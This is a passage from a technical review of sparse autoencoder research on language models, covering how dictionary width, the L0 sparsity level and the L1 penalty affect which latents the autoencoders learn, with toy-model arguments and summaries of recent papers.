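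The toy result is solid, but the language-model measure has two weaknesses. First, the number of new latents stays at 64 while the average covers the whole dictionary. If each new latent changes only a few old ones, the average will fall with width even if those few change as much as before. Second, random directions are a weak control. Latents tend to lie in the parts of activation space with the most variance, so even training drift unrelated to hedging could overlap with new latents more than with random directions. A small positive value at 65,536 latents is therefore weak evidence of hedging at that width. The argument that hedging persists there rests more on two plausible premises, which Chanin and colleagues also give: even very wide SAEs still miss features, and nearly every feature in a language model correlates with some other.

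### Splitting, absorption and composition

The obvious remedy for hedging is a wider dictionary, but extra latents do not all go to missing features.

Feature splitting occurs when several specific latents in a wide SAE replace one broad latent in a narrower SAE. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a latent for base64 text (data encoded as characters) split into three in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask found one weekday latent in a GPT-2 Small SAE with 768 latents and a separate latent for each day in one with 49,152. The broad latent's direction was close to the mean of the specific ones. This kind of splitting loses little, since a researcher can still recover "weekday" by grouping the seven latents. But the number of latents for a topic then reflects the SAE's width more than the studied model.

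Feature absorption, which arises when one feature implies another, as "Detroit" implies "US city", is harder to notice. Let $f_1$ stand for "US city" and $f_2$ for whatever is specific to Detroit, and suppose the SAE has a latent for each. In the faithful solution, both latents fire on Detroit. The SAE can get the same reconstruction with one active latent if the Detroit latent writes $f_1 + f_2$ and the city latent does not fire. The city latent's encoder row only has to change from $f_1$ to $f_1 - f_2$, which gives a pre-activation of $1 - 1 = 0$ on Detroit. Any penalty on active latents favours the second solution.

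The city latent's decoder direction is still exactly $f_1$, and its strongest examples are still US cities, so a researcher could not learn from either that the latent misses Detroit. In the hierarchical toy case, an SAE with one latent gets the direction wrong, and adding a second latent makes the firing pattern wrong instead. Chanin and colleagues conclude that narrowing an SAE to reduce absorption increases hedging, and they report the same trade-off within Matryoshka SAEs, which nest narrow dictionaries inside a wide one.

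Composition, where one latent represents a combination of features, can occur without a hierarchy among those features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. Both reconstruct every coloured shape exactly. If decoder columns have length one, the nine-latent dictionary also lowers the L1 penalty on each coloured shape from 2 to about 1.41. Under TopK, using one latent instead of two leaves a slot free to reconstruct something else.

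A single "blue square" latent replaces two active latents, "blue" and "square", with one. This makes the code sparser even if colour and shape are statistically independent, so the combined latent is no evidence that the studied model treats blue squares as a unit. The larger dictionary also no longer has a general latent for "blue", only three latents that each cover a third of the blue shapes. Composition is mainly a problem of wide dictionaries because it needs spare width. Ten colours and ten shapes take 20 latents separately and 100 in combination.

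### Stitching dictionaries of different widths

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that can't be divided further. They tested completeness by moving latents between SAEs of different widths, which they call stitching. They used eight L1 SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, each twice as wide as the last, from 768 to 98,304 latents. All eight had the same sparsity coefficient and 300 million training tokens. As width increased, L0 stayed between 35 and 44, while the mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. They also used two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

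Stitching works because a reconstruction is a sum of contributions from individual latents. A researcher can add only one latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent supplies something that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represents the same information and now adds it twice.

Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted them by many-to-one matching on decoder directions. A latent from the larger SAE counts as a reconstruction latent if it has a match in the smaller SAE, and as novel if it has none. They chose a matching threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma based on where insertion began to raise the error, so the shares of novel latents are not comparable between the two models.

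Bussmann and Leask give the full count for one pair of GPT-2 SAEs. They inserted each of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents separately into the smaller SAE, which has 768.

| Group | Lowered the error | Raised the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel (cosine at most 0.7) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction (cosine above 0.7) | 281 | 598 | 879 |

In the novel group, 96% of the latents lowered the error. One of them fires on "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller SAE has a cosine similarity of only 0.35 to it and fires on words such as "suggest" and "note". On inputs where the "make sure" latent fires, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error is 0.29 higher. Inserting all 657 novel latents together lowered the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, roughly half the gap between the two SAEs.

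The reconstruction group is more mixed, because almost a third of it also lowered the error. Shrinkage from the L1 penalty may explain some of these cases. The smaller SAE's reconstruction tends to be too small along each direction, and a near-duplicate can make up part of the shortfall.

A cosine threshold can also misclassify latents produced by splitting as novel. Suppose a larger SAE has seven equally similar day-of-the-week latents, and their mean is the smaller SAE's broad weekday latent. Each day latent has a cosine of at least 0.7 with the broad latent only if the day latents have cosines of at least 0.41 with one another. If they are less similar than that, all seven would count as novel under a 0.7 threshold, even though the smaller SAE already covered weekdays coarsely.

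Most of the novel latents come from the change in width rather than random variation between runs. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same width and found that 94% of latents had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7. When they compared the SAE with 1,536 latents to the one with 768, only 57% of the larger SAE's latents had such a counterpart.

Reconstruction latents can't simply be added, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in. They linked every pair of latents with a cosine similarity above the threshold and swapped each linked group as a whole. Most individual swaps raised the error somewhat, but swaps almost always lowered L0, so the larger SAE was encoding similar information with fewer active latents. They moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by first adding the novel latents and then swapping the linked groups, and the error fell on average at both stages.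 The same procedure worked between the two Gemma Scope SAEs.

These results show that the smaller SAEs were incomplete, and that many latents in a larger SAE replace latents from a smaller one instead of adding to them. In some linked groups, one latent in the larger SAE was close to several in the smaller. Splitting cannot explain this pattern, but composition would produce it. For example, a "blue square" latent would lie midway between "blue" and "square", with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each.

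### Decomposing the latents themselves

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents in a large SAE can be broken down further by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" treats each direction as an activation and rewrites it as a sum of a few "meta-latents". They applied it to the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, using 2,304 meta-latents, of which an average of four were active per direction.

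The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein. Its active meta-latents correspond to science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby breaks down into sports activities, sports leagues, references to Ireland, and words starting with R. The meta-latents for an Android latent include mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

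Leask and colleagues tested such descriptions on 1,000 latents. They gave GPT-4o-mini the explanations of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. They also found that meta-latents resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs about as wide as the meta-SAE. When they replaced each meta-latent direction with its nearest counterpart from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. This is good evidence that the directions in a wide SAE are partly sums of directions that a narrower SAE learns.

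Those sums don't clearly rule out the Einstein latent as a basic unit. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the listed parts leave out much of each direction. A model could also represent Einstein as a separate feature whose direction lies near those of related features. That direction would then decompose into "scientist" and "German" even if the model never computed it from them. And a meta-SAE is an SAE with a chosen width, so a different number of meta-latents might divide "scientist" further or leave "Einstein" whole. Meta-SAEs therefore provide strong evidence that larger dictionaries don't settle on indivisible units, but they can't establish which units are indivisible.

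Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of indivisible features, and that the choice of width is subjective. They recommend trying several widths and choosing by the task, but acknowledge that their methods do not identify the right width for a given task. Their own results show how difficult the choice can be. When they measured how well the single best latent classified texts on eight datasets, the effect of width varied by dataset. In another test, they removed latents associated with one class and checked whether only that class's classifier got worse. The score generally fell as width grew, but not steadily.

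Many studies report results at only one width. In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) compared SAEs with 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as activation dimensions, trained on a model that outlines brain tumours in scans. The narrowest gave broad, less interpretable latents, and the widest gave fragmented ones, many of them dead. They chose a factor of 16 for all their experiments, so their finding that models trained on adult and paediatric tumours share 58.9% of latents was measured only at that width. Splitting could raise or lower the figure, depending on whether the two SAEs split the same latents in the same way.

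### Wider dictionaries fire less reliably

Absorption should cause latents in wide SAEs to miss some inputs they appear to cover. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. For each latent, they collected 15 short texts that activate it and asked a language model to write ten similar ones. A latent's firing reliability is the share of these new texts on which it fires. They didn't give the language model a description of the latent, so a vague description could not lower the score.

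Tian and colleagues applied the test to 29 Gemma Scope SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Average firing reliability was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with about a million, so the share of new texts that a typical latent misses roughly doubled. Reliability still fell with width after they controlled for how often latents fire. It also fell in smaller SAEs of seven types, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M and compared at an L0 of about 80.

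Poorly written test texts could produce the same pattern, so Tian and colleagues had human annotators judge a sample without knowing where each text came from. The annotators rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. They judged only one of the 62 failed texts to be unrelated.

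A latent can also seem interpretable and still be unreliable. In one SAE with a million latents, 1,347 of those tested scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability measure, but 82 of these fired on at most half of the new texts.

The averages cover only part of each dictionary. Tian and colleagues excluded latents with too few examples in 2 million tokens and latents that often stopped firing on shortened examples. This removed 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one, so the average for the million-latent dictionary covers about a fifth of its latents. The comparison leaves out most rare latents, which are a main reason for training such a wide SAE.

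The result also doesn't show that absorption is the cause. A split latent may respond to a distinction too fine for the language model or the annotators to notice. If it fires on "Monday" only in sports reports, and the 15 examples don't make this obvious, new sentences about Mondays will often fail to activate it. The latent would then be consistent but narrower than it looks. Whether the cause is absorption or splitting, a researcher who labels the latent "Monday" will overestimate what it covers, and this will happen more often in wider SAEs.

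### Would a wide enough dictionary converge?

The two-latent toy experiments support the view that hedging disappears once every feature has a latent, so these SAEs may still be too small. Whether a large enough dictionary would also stop producing novel latents and settle on the true features depends on where the next latent goes when a dictionary grows.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as an allocation problem. Feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, and its loss when present is $L_i(n_i)$. An SAE with $N$ latents minimizes

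$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

They assume that frequencies fall as a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$.

If every feature is either present or absent, one latent is enough to reconstruct it and a second adds nothing. The best allocation of $N$ latents is therefore one for each of the $N$ most frequent features, so doubling the width doubles the number of features found.

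Some features may instead vary continuously, like a position on a circle. Michaud and colleagues call these feature manifolds. One latent can reconstruct such a feature only roughly, but more latents can "tile" it by each covering a smaller arc. When the researchers trained L1 SAEs of different widths on points from a circle, the loss kept falling as width increased, until the SAE had dozens of latents.

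Suppose the loss for every feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. At the best allocation an extra latent is worth equally much wherever it goes, which gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found still grows in proportion to the width. If $\beta$ is smaller, the most common features take a fixed proportion of all latents however large the dictionary becomes, and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, a dictionary ten times as wide finds 6.8 times as many features. A single manifold can be enough to keep the number of features found far below the number of latents. In a simulation where only the most frequent feature was continuous, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

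Michaud and colleagues do not claim that real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a language model. They also found that when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the benefit of extra latents levelled off early and the SAEs did not tile the manifold. If features in real models have this shape, manifolds may do little harm.

But even the favourable case does not amount to convergence on the true features. The model assumes that each latent serves a single feature and that features are orthogonal, which rules out absorption and composition. In the colour and shape example, all six features already have latents, yet replacing them with latents for the nine combinations still lowers the loss. A dictionary can therefore keep changing even after every feature has a latent.

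Results from classical dictionary learning, the older mathematical study of the same problem, support this. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that a unique answer requires strong assumptions. One such assumption is about the dictionary's "spark", the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than $2m$, no activation has two different descriptions that each use at most $m$ latents. A dictionary with latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square" has a spark of at most 3, because the third direction is a scaled sum of the other two. The guarantee therefore fails if two latents may fire together. Widening the dictionary can't fix this, since adding directions can lower the spark but never raise it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reviews two proofs that SAEs recover the true features, and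 both assume that the features are very sparse.

With synthetic data, the researcher knows the true features and can test directly whether an SAE recovers them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, generated data from 256 features in 64 dimensions, with about eight or fewer active at a time, and trained 200 L1 SAEs across ten settings. None recovered all the features, although their reconstructions were almost perfect. Width had the largest effect of anything he varied. With other settings equal, increasing the width from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of features that had a latent with cosine similarity above 0.95 from 0.1% to 3.6%.

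The wider SAEs were also the only ones in which two latents closely matched the same feature, which happened in 5 of 20 runs. These duplicates appeared while more than 96% of the features still lacked a close match. A dictionary can therefore duplicate some features before it represents all of them.

However, the experiment is a poor model of a typical language-model SAE, because between 23% and 48% of latents were active on each input, roughly 10 to 28 times the share of true features active. Training one setting for twice as long changed almost nothing, so stopping early does not fully explain the failure there. Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs came close to full recovery on a smaller synthetic problem when given the correct width and $k$. Plascencia's result therefore shows that convergence can fail badly even when the SAE has as many latents as there are features, or twice as many, but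 it does not show that failure is inevitable.

In a language model, researchers cannot compare the latents with the true features, but they can check a necessary condition, which is that separate runs agree. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that if runs at the same setting find different dictionaries, they cannot all have found the true one. A claim that a very wide SAE has converged therefore requires at least a second run at that width.

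## What the sparsity level changes

Two SAEs of the same width can learn different dictionaries if one uses 50 latents per input and the other 200. Researchers have mostly treated the choice of this number, called L0, as neutral. They usually compare types of SAE by plotting reconstruction error against L0, which makes it look as if lowering L0 only trades some accuracy for a shorter description. On this view, a very high L0 is bad because a description with thousands of parts explains little, but all reasonably low values are equally valid.

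Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, which depends on how many features are present in an average activation. Setting L0 too low or too high changes the directions the latents learn. They think setting it too low may be the worse mistake, and that L0 is too low in most public SAEs.

### A small shortfall in L0

Their first test used synthetic activations with five features at right angles in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature was present in 40% of inputs, so inputs contained two features on average, a number they call the true L0. One feature, $f_0$, had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE trained at an L0 of 2 recovered all five features.

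Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained an SAE at an L0 of 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because it fixes only the average over a batch. Training moved this SAE away from the correct dictionary even though it started there, so a failure to find the right answer can't explain the result. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of $f_0$ but no component of one another. When the correlations were made negative, the same four latents gained a negative component of $f_0$ instead, and when there was no correlation, the latents didn't mix features.

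The mixing grew as the correlation became stronger and as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents barely resembled the true features.

The negative components may matter more in practice, because most topics in language rarely occur together. A latent for French poetry could contain small negative components for "Harry Potter" and many other unrelated topics. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this helps explain the disappointing results of steering, where researchers add a latent's direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

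### Why the loss rewards mixing

The cause resembles feature hedging in narrow SAEs, except that here the SAE has too few active latents per input rather than too few latents in total. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give an example with two features of equal strength and an SAE that can use only one latent per input. Feature $f_1$ occurs alone in 40% of inputs, both features occur together in another 40%, and neither occurs in the remaining 20%.

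With the correct dictionary, the SAE reconstructs $f_1$ perfectly when it occurs alone. When $f_1$ and $f_2$ both occur, it can reconstruct only one of them and has a squared error of 1, so the average error is 0.40. If the latent for $f_1$ instead points along $0.6f_1 + 0.4f_2$, the error is 0.31 when $f_1$ occurs alone and 0.08 when both occur, averaging about 0.15.

Keeping the latent for $f_1$ and replacing the one for $f_2$ with a latent for $f_1 + f_2$ eliminates the error, as in the earlier $(4, 3)$ example with $k=1$.

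Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a more general result for TopK SAEs without biases. Suppose the SAE has the correct dictionary, and tilt the latent for feature $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$. On inputs where latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present but misses the top $k$, the tilt recovers a little of the missing feature. This lowers the squared error by about $2\varepsilon m_i m_j$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. On all other inputs the tilt raises the error by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is much smaller when $\varepsilon$ is small. The slope of the average error at the correct dictionary is therefore

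$$-2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A] < 0,$$

where $A$ is the event that latent $i$ fires while feature $j$ is present but left out. Gradient descent moves away from the correct dictionary even if training starts there.

The proof doesn't fully match the experiments. Because both strengths are positive, it implies positive mixing in every case, even for features that are negatively correlated or uncorrelated. The mismatch is probably because the proof omits the decoder's constant offset. As with hedging in narrow SAEs, an offset would make the mixing positive, negative or zero depending on the correlation.

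The proof's condition also holds for TopK whenever some inputs contain more than $k$ features. If the number of features varies between inputs, setting $k$ to the average still leaves many inputs with too few latents. This is less of a problem for BatchTopK, which can use fewer latents on simple inputs and more on complicated ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their BatchTopK results to carry over to TopK, but they did not test this, and based on their proof, TopK may need a $k$ well above the average.

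### Fifty features, and an L0 that is too high

The larger toy model has 50 features at right angles in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them. The most common feature occurs in 34.5% of inputs and the rarest in 5%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true L0 as 11. (The stated frequencies add up to about 9.9, so the simulated features presumably fired slightly more often than that.)

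At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent contained parts of other features, and the latents for common features were the most distorted. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features.

When L0 is too high, the SAE has more active latents than it needs, and several dictionaries can reconstruct the data perfectly, so reconstruction error can't identify the correct one. Suppose two features lie along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and an SAE has two latents along $(1, -0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$. If both latents can fire at once, they can reconstruct any mixture of the two features exactly. For example, the input $(1, 0)$ is $\tfrac{4}{3}$ of the first latent plus $\tfrac{2}{3}$ of the second. If only one latent could fire per input, only the correct dictionary would reconstruct $(1, 0)$ exactly.

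If L0 is too low, the loss pushes the SAE away from the correct dictionary. If L0 is too high, the loss doesn't push the SAE towards the correct dictionary, but some latents may end up correct anyway. This could explain why setting L0 too low does more damage than setting it too high.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed L0 during training. They started one SAE at 20 and another at 2, moved both gradually to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, then trained them at 11 for another 5,000. The SAE that started high learned the correct features. The one that started low kept many incorrect ones, which they take as a sign that it was stuck in a local minimum. It may instead have needed more time, because it had enough active latents only in the last sixth of training. In either case, lowering L0 to its target seems safer than raising it.

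### What sparsity–reconstruction plots hide

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the correct SAE by hand for a toy model with 50 features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared reconstruction error was 4.88. The SAE trained at the same L0 learned the wrong features but had an error of only 2.73.

The trained SAE had lower reconstruction error than the correct SAE at every L0 below 11, even at an L0 of 1, where the trained SAE's latents looked almost nothing like the features. Someone using a sparsity–reconstruction plot to choose between them would discard the correct SAE.

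That is a serious problem for comparisons between types of SAE. If type A reconstructs better than type B at an L0 of 30, it may have found better features, or it may be better at mixing them. We can't tell which from the plot unless 30 is at or above the true L0, which nobody knows for a language model. Despite the toy result, the plots are still useful for showing how much of the activation an SAE accounts for, because an SAE that leaves out most of it is a poor description however clean its latents are.

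### Estimating the right L0 from the decoder

Since the true L0 of a language model is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that doesn't require knowing the features. Their introduction describes a score based on projecting activations onto the decoder, but the score they go on to define, decoder pairwise cosine similarity, uses the decoder alone:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|.$$

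Here $m$ is the width and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. To compute the score:

1. Scale every decoder direction to length one.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of latents in the dictionary.
3. Take the absolute value of each.
4. Average over all pairs.

The reasoning is that latents become more alike when they absorb parts of the same feature. Suppose the true features are at right angles and two latents each contain 0.3 of a common feature $g$. Their cosine rises from 0 to $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. If one of them contains −0.3 instead, the cosine is −0.09, and taking the absolute value keeps the two cases from cancelling. A researcher trains SAEs at many values of L0 and looks for the value with the lowest score.

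In the toy model with 50 features, the average score over five seeds was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still roughly lowest there when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso forced the features to overlap by fitting them into 40 dimensions.

A low score doesn't by itself show that the latents mean anything, because an untrained dictionary of random directions would also score low, averaging about 0.017 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. The score is useful only for comparing trained SAEs. Because it averages over every pair of latents, it can also miss mixing confined to part of the dictionary. If a tenth of the latents each contained 0.3 of the same feature, only 1% of pairs would be affected, and the average would rise by less than 0.001.

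The score also counts every similarity between latents as a fault. Some true features, such as those for different days of the week, may have similar directions. A dictionary that made those directions less similar would then have a lower score, even though its directions would be wrong.

### Sweeps on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens and used three seeds at each L0. They checked the score against a benchmark of more than 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a simple classifier uses only a few latents to detect a labelled property of a text.

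On Llama, the score had a clear minimum, as in the toy model. On Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a long range above that, with its minimum somewhere in that range. In both models, probing worked best at an L0 of about 200, near the "elbow" where the score starts to rise sharply as L0 decreases.

Another sweep on layer 12 of Gemma, with a billion tokens per SAE, compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU. The score was lowest at about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Probing performance again peaked near the elbow.

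These sweeps are good evidence that a very low L0 harms SAEs of this kind, since two different measures get worse together, but weaker evidence that 200 is the correct value. In the toy model, the score was lowest at the true L0, but for language models Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rely on the elbow of the curve, which they located by eye. Probing also measures how well latents fit properties that people chose to label, which may not be the features the model uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the score is better at ruling out clearly wrong values than at finding the best one, and recommend using it alongside tests such as probing. The score may be most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where no labelled probing tasks exist.

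They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise the score. This worked well in toy models but took a lot of tuning in language models, partly because the score changes so little when L0 is just above the correct value.

### One L0 may not suit every latent

A single average may be the wrong thing to look for. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected training activations onto the decoder directions of the layer-12 BatchTopK SAEs and plotted the distribution of the projections. If latents contain parts of many features, most activations should have sizeable positive or negative projections on them, making the distribution wide. It was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and much narrower at 200.

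At an L0 of 750, the centre of the distribution was even narrower than at 200, but a large hump had appeared at projections above 10. They suspect that some latents were cleaner than before while others had begun to mix features. If so, the same L0 could be too high for some latents and too low for others.

This would also help explain why JumpReLU SAEs did better than BatchTopK SAEs when L0 was above the best value. JumpReLU's decoder score rose much less, and it did much better at probing. A trained BatchTopK SAE applies one threshold to all latents, whereas JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each. In the toy model with 50 features, JumpReLU SAEs also ended up near the true L0 for a wide range of penalty coefficients. The thresholds of the Gemma SAEs varied more between latents as L0 rose, which fits the explanation. But the two types also differ in their training losses, so the experiment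 doesn't show that separate thresholds caused JumpReLU's better results.

### Are most public SAEs too sparse?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso collected the L0 values of public SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, whenever a companion software library included them. Most were below 100, whereas their estimate of the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is 200 to 250. They conclude that most SAEs in use have an L0 that is too low.

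If they are right, this affects much of the evidence on width. For example, the GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues stitched together had L0 values between 35 and 44. Some of the combined latents in wide dictionaries might then come from L0 being too low, although nobody has estimated the correct L0 for that layer of GPT-2.

The claim is broader than the evidence. The sweeps cover a few layers of two small models, and the correct L0 probably differs between models and layers. It also depends on width. One of the paper's experiments used SAEs with only 25 latents on the toy model with 50 features. An SAE that narrow should learn the 25 most common features. An average input contains 7.6 of these, and the decoder score was lowest near an L0 of 7.6 rather than 11. Even at that L0, the latents contained parts of the features that had no latent, so the correct L0 did not remove the hedging caused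 by narrow width.

A researcher therefore can't assume that the figure of 200 applies to an SAE with a different width, and comparing widths at a fixed L0 may put one SAE closer to its best L0 than the other. The evidence is reasonably strong that an L0 well below 100 is too low for SAEs of about the tested width on layer 12 of Gemma, but this is only a plausible guess for public SAEs in general.

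### Do other synthetic tests agree?

Song and colleagues ran a similar test with TopK. They generated data from 40 features, exactly eight of them active on each input, and trained SAEs with 40 latents at $k$ from 2 to 16, five times each. Recovery, measured as the mean correlation coefficient between the learned and true directions, peaked at $k=8$. It fell sharply at smaller $k$ and more slowly at larger $k$.

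This matches the toy results of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso in where the peak lies and which side of it is worse. Unlike them, Song and colleagues chose the active features at random, without building in any correlations. They also explain the sharp fall more simply, saying that an SAE with too few active latents must merge or ignore some features. They advise researchers who are unsure of the true sparsity to set $k$ slightly too high, at about 1.2 to 1.5 times their best estimate.

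However, the data in this test had only eight dimensions, so the peak falls at the number of dimensions as well as at the true sparsity. Any eight independent directions span the whole space, which makes good reconstruction much easier from $k=8$ upwards whatever the features are, and the peak could partly reflect that. The guarantee of a unique dictionary also can't hold here, because it requires a spark above $2k = 16$, and any nine directions in eight dimensions are linearly dependent. The chance level for recovery scores is also high, because a random direction in eight dimensions typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.75 with the nearest of 40 others.

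The toy model with 50 features in 40 dimensions doesn't have this problem, since its true L0 of 11 is far below the number of dimensions. It is the better evidence that the best L0 follows the number of active features.

For real models, Song and colleagues suggest sweeping $k$ and looking for values at which separate runs agree. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they tried values of $k$ from 20 to 640 and report the best agreement at 80 for both TopK and BatchTopK, while the decoder score and probing give an L0 of roughly 200. Song and colleagues trained their SAEs on half as many tokens as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did, which may account for some of the gap. Agreement alone is a risky guide to L0, since runs can share the same wrong directions.

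In his experiments with 256 features in 64 dimensions, Plascencia ran a preregistered sweep over the L1 penalty, training 20 SAEs with 256 latents at each of five coefficients. Half of the feature pairs in this data were nested, meaning that one feature never occurred without the other, and an average input contained about six features.

| $\lambda$ | Median of each feature's highest cosine | Features with a cosine of at least 0.90 | Active latents per input |
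|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.47 | 2.2 | 80 |
| 0.0003 | 0.51 | 9.6 | 75 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 15.4 | 78 |
| 0.003 | 0.73 | 23.1 | 115 |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.0 | 122 |

Recovery was best at a middle penalty value, which fits the idea that a penalty can be too weak or too strong. Even there, only 23 of the 256 features had a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.90 or more.

All five settings in the sweep had far more active latents than the true L0, so the sweep does not test whether recovery peaks there. Within that range, being closer to the true L0 did not improve recovery, since the best setting had 115 active latents and worse ones had 75 to 80. These counts include any latent with a value above $10^{-8}$, so some may have contributed almost nothing.

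Plascencia also looked for merged features and found none. He counted a latent as merged only if it was very close to a combination of exactly two features, so this result does not contradict the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe. A latent with small parts of ten features would not qualify, and an incorrect L0 produces that kind of mixing in a toy model with many correlated features.

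He then repeated the experiment across all 165 combinations of penalty, width and share of nested pairs, using small random batches instead of the full dataset at each training step. None of these 3,300 SAEs recovered all the features either. At the best setting, with 512 latents and a middle penalty, the SAEs found close matches for 4.6% of the features.

The L1 penalty itself may prevent the SAE from reaching the true L0. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.01 made the latents' values smaller, as L1 usually does, but increased the number of active latents from 78 to 122. A researcher who kept raising the coefficient to get a sparser SAE would have made it less sparse.

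## What the form of the penalty changes

Even where a higher L1 coefficient lowers L0, it also changes the values of the latents that stay active. Two SAEs with the same width and L0 can therefore decompose the same activations differently if one reached that L0 through L1 and the other through a hard rule such as BatchTopK. In one well-documented case, L1 produced thousands of latents that seemed to show what chat training adds to a language model, but most of them did not.

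### Why L1 shrinks latent values

Take a feature that is present with strength $s$, and a latent whose direction matches it exactly. If the latent has value $z$, L1 training minimizes

$$(s - z)^2 + \lambda z \quad \text{over } z \ge 0.$$

The slope of this expression is $-2(s - z) + \lambda$, which is zero at $z = s - \lambda/2$. If that number is negative, the best value is 0, so

$$z = \max(0,\; s - \lambda/2).$$

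With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of strength 1 gets a value of 0.8 and a feature of strength 0.15 gets 0, an effect called shrinkage.

If we replace L1 with a fixed penalty $c$ for firing, the penalty no longer grows with the latent's value, so the best value when it fires is the full $s$. Firing lowers the total loss if $s^2$, the error from not firing, exceeds $c$. With $c = 0.04$, the latent fires whenever $s$ is above 0.2, the same threshold as under L1 with $\lambda = 0.4$.

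| Strength of the feature | Value under L1 | Value under a fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

The latent fires on the same inputs in both columns, so L0 is the same, but its activation values differ. The L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from every active latent, so weak features lose the largest share of their activation.

JumpReLU training uses a fixed penalty of this kind. TopK and BatchTopK don't penalize activation values either, but they select active latents by ranking their activations. With $k=2$, TopK keeps a feature of strength 0.3 if the only other feature has strength 1, and drops it if a third feature has strength 0.8. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.2 fires in both cases.

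The two kinds of penalty also favor different dictionaries. If two copies of a latent, each with value 0.5, replace one latent with value 1, the number of active latents doubles but the L1 penalty stays the same. L1 therefore doesn't discourage duplicates, which may be one reason Plascencia found some in his L1 SAEs. Penalizing the count favors combined latents more strongly than L1 does, since the earlier "blue square" latent halves the count but lowers the L1 penalty by only 29%.

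### Separating detection from magnitude

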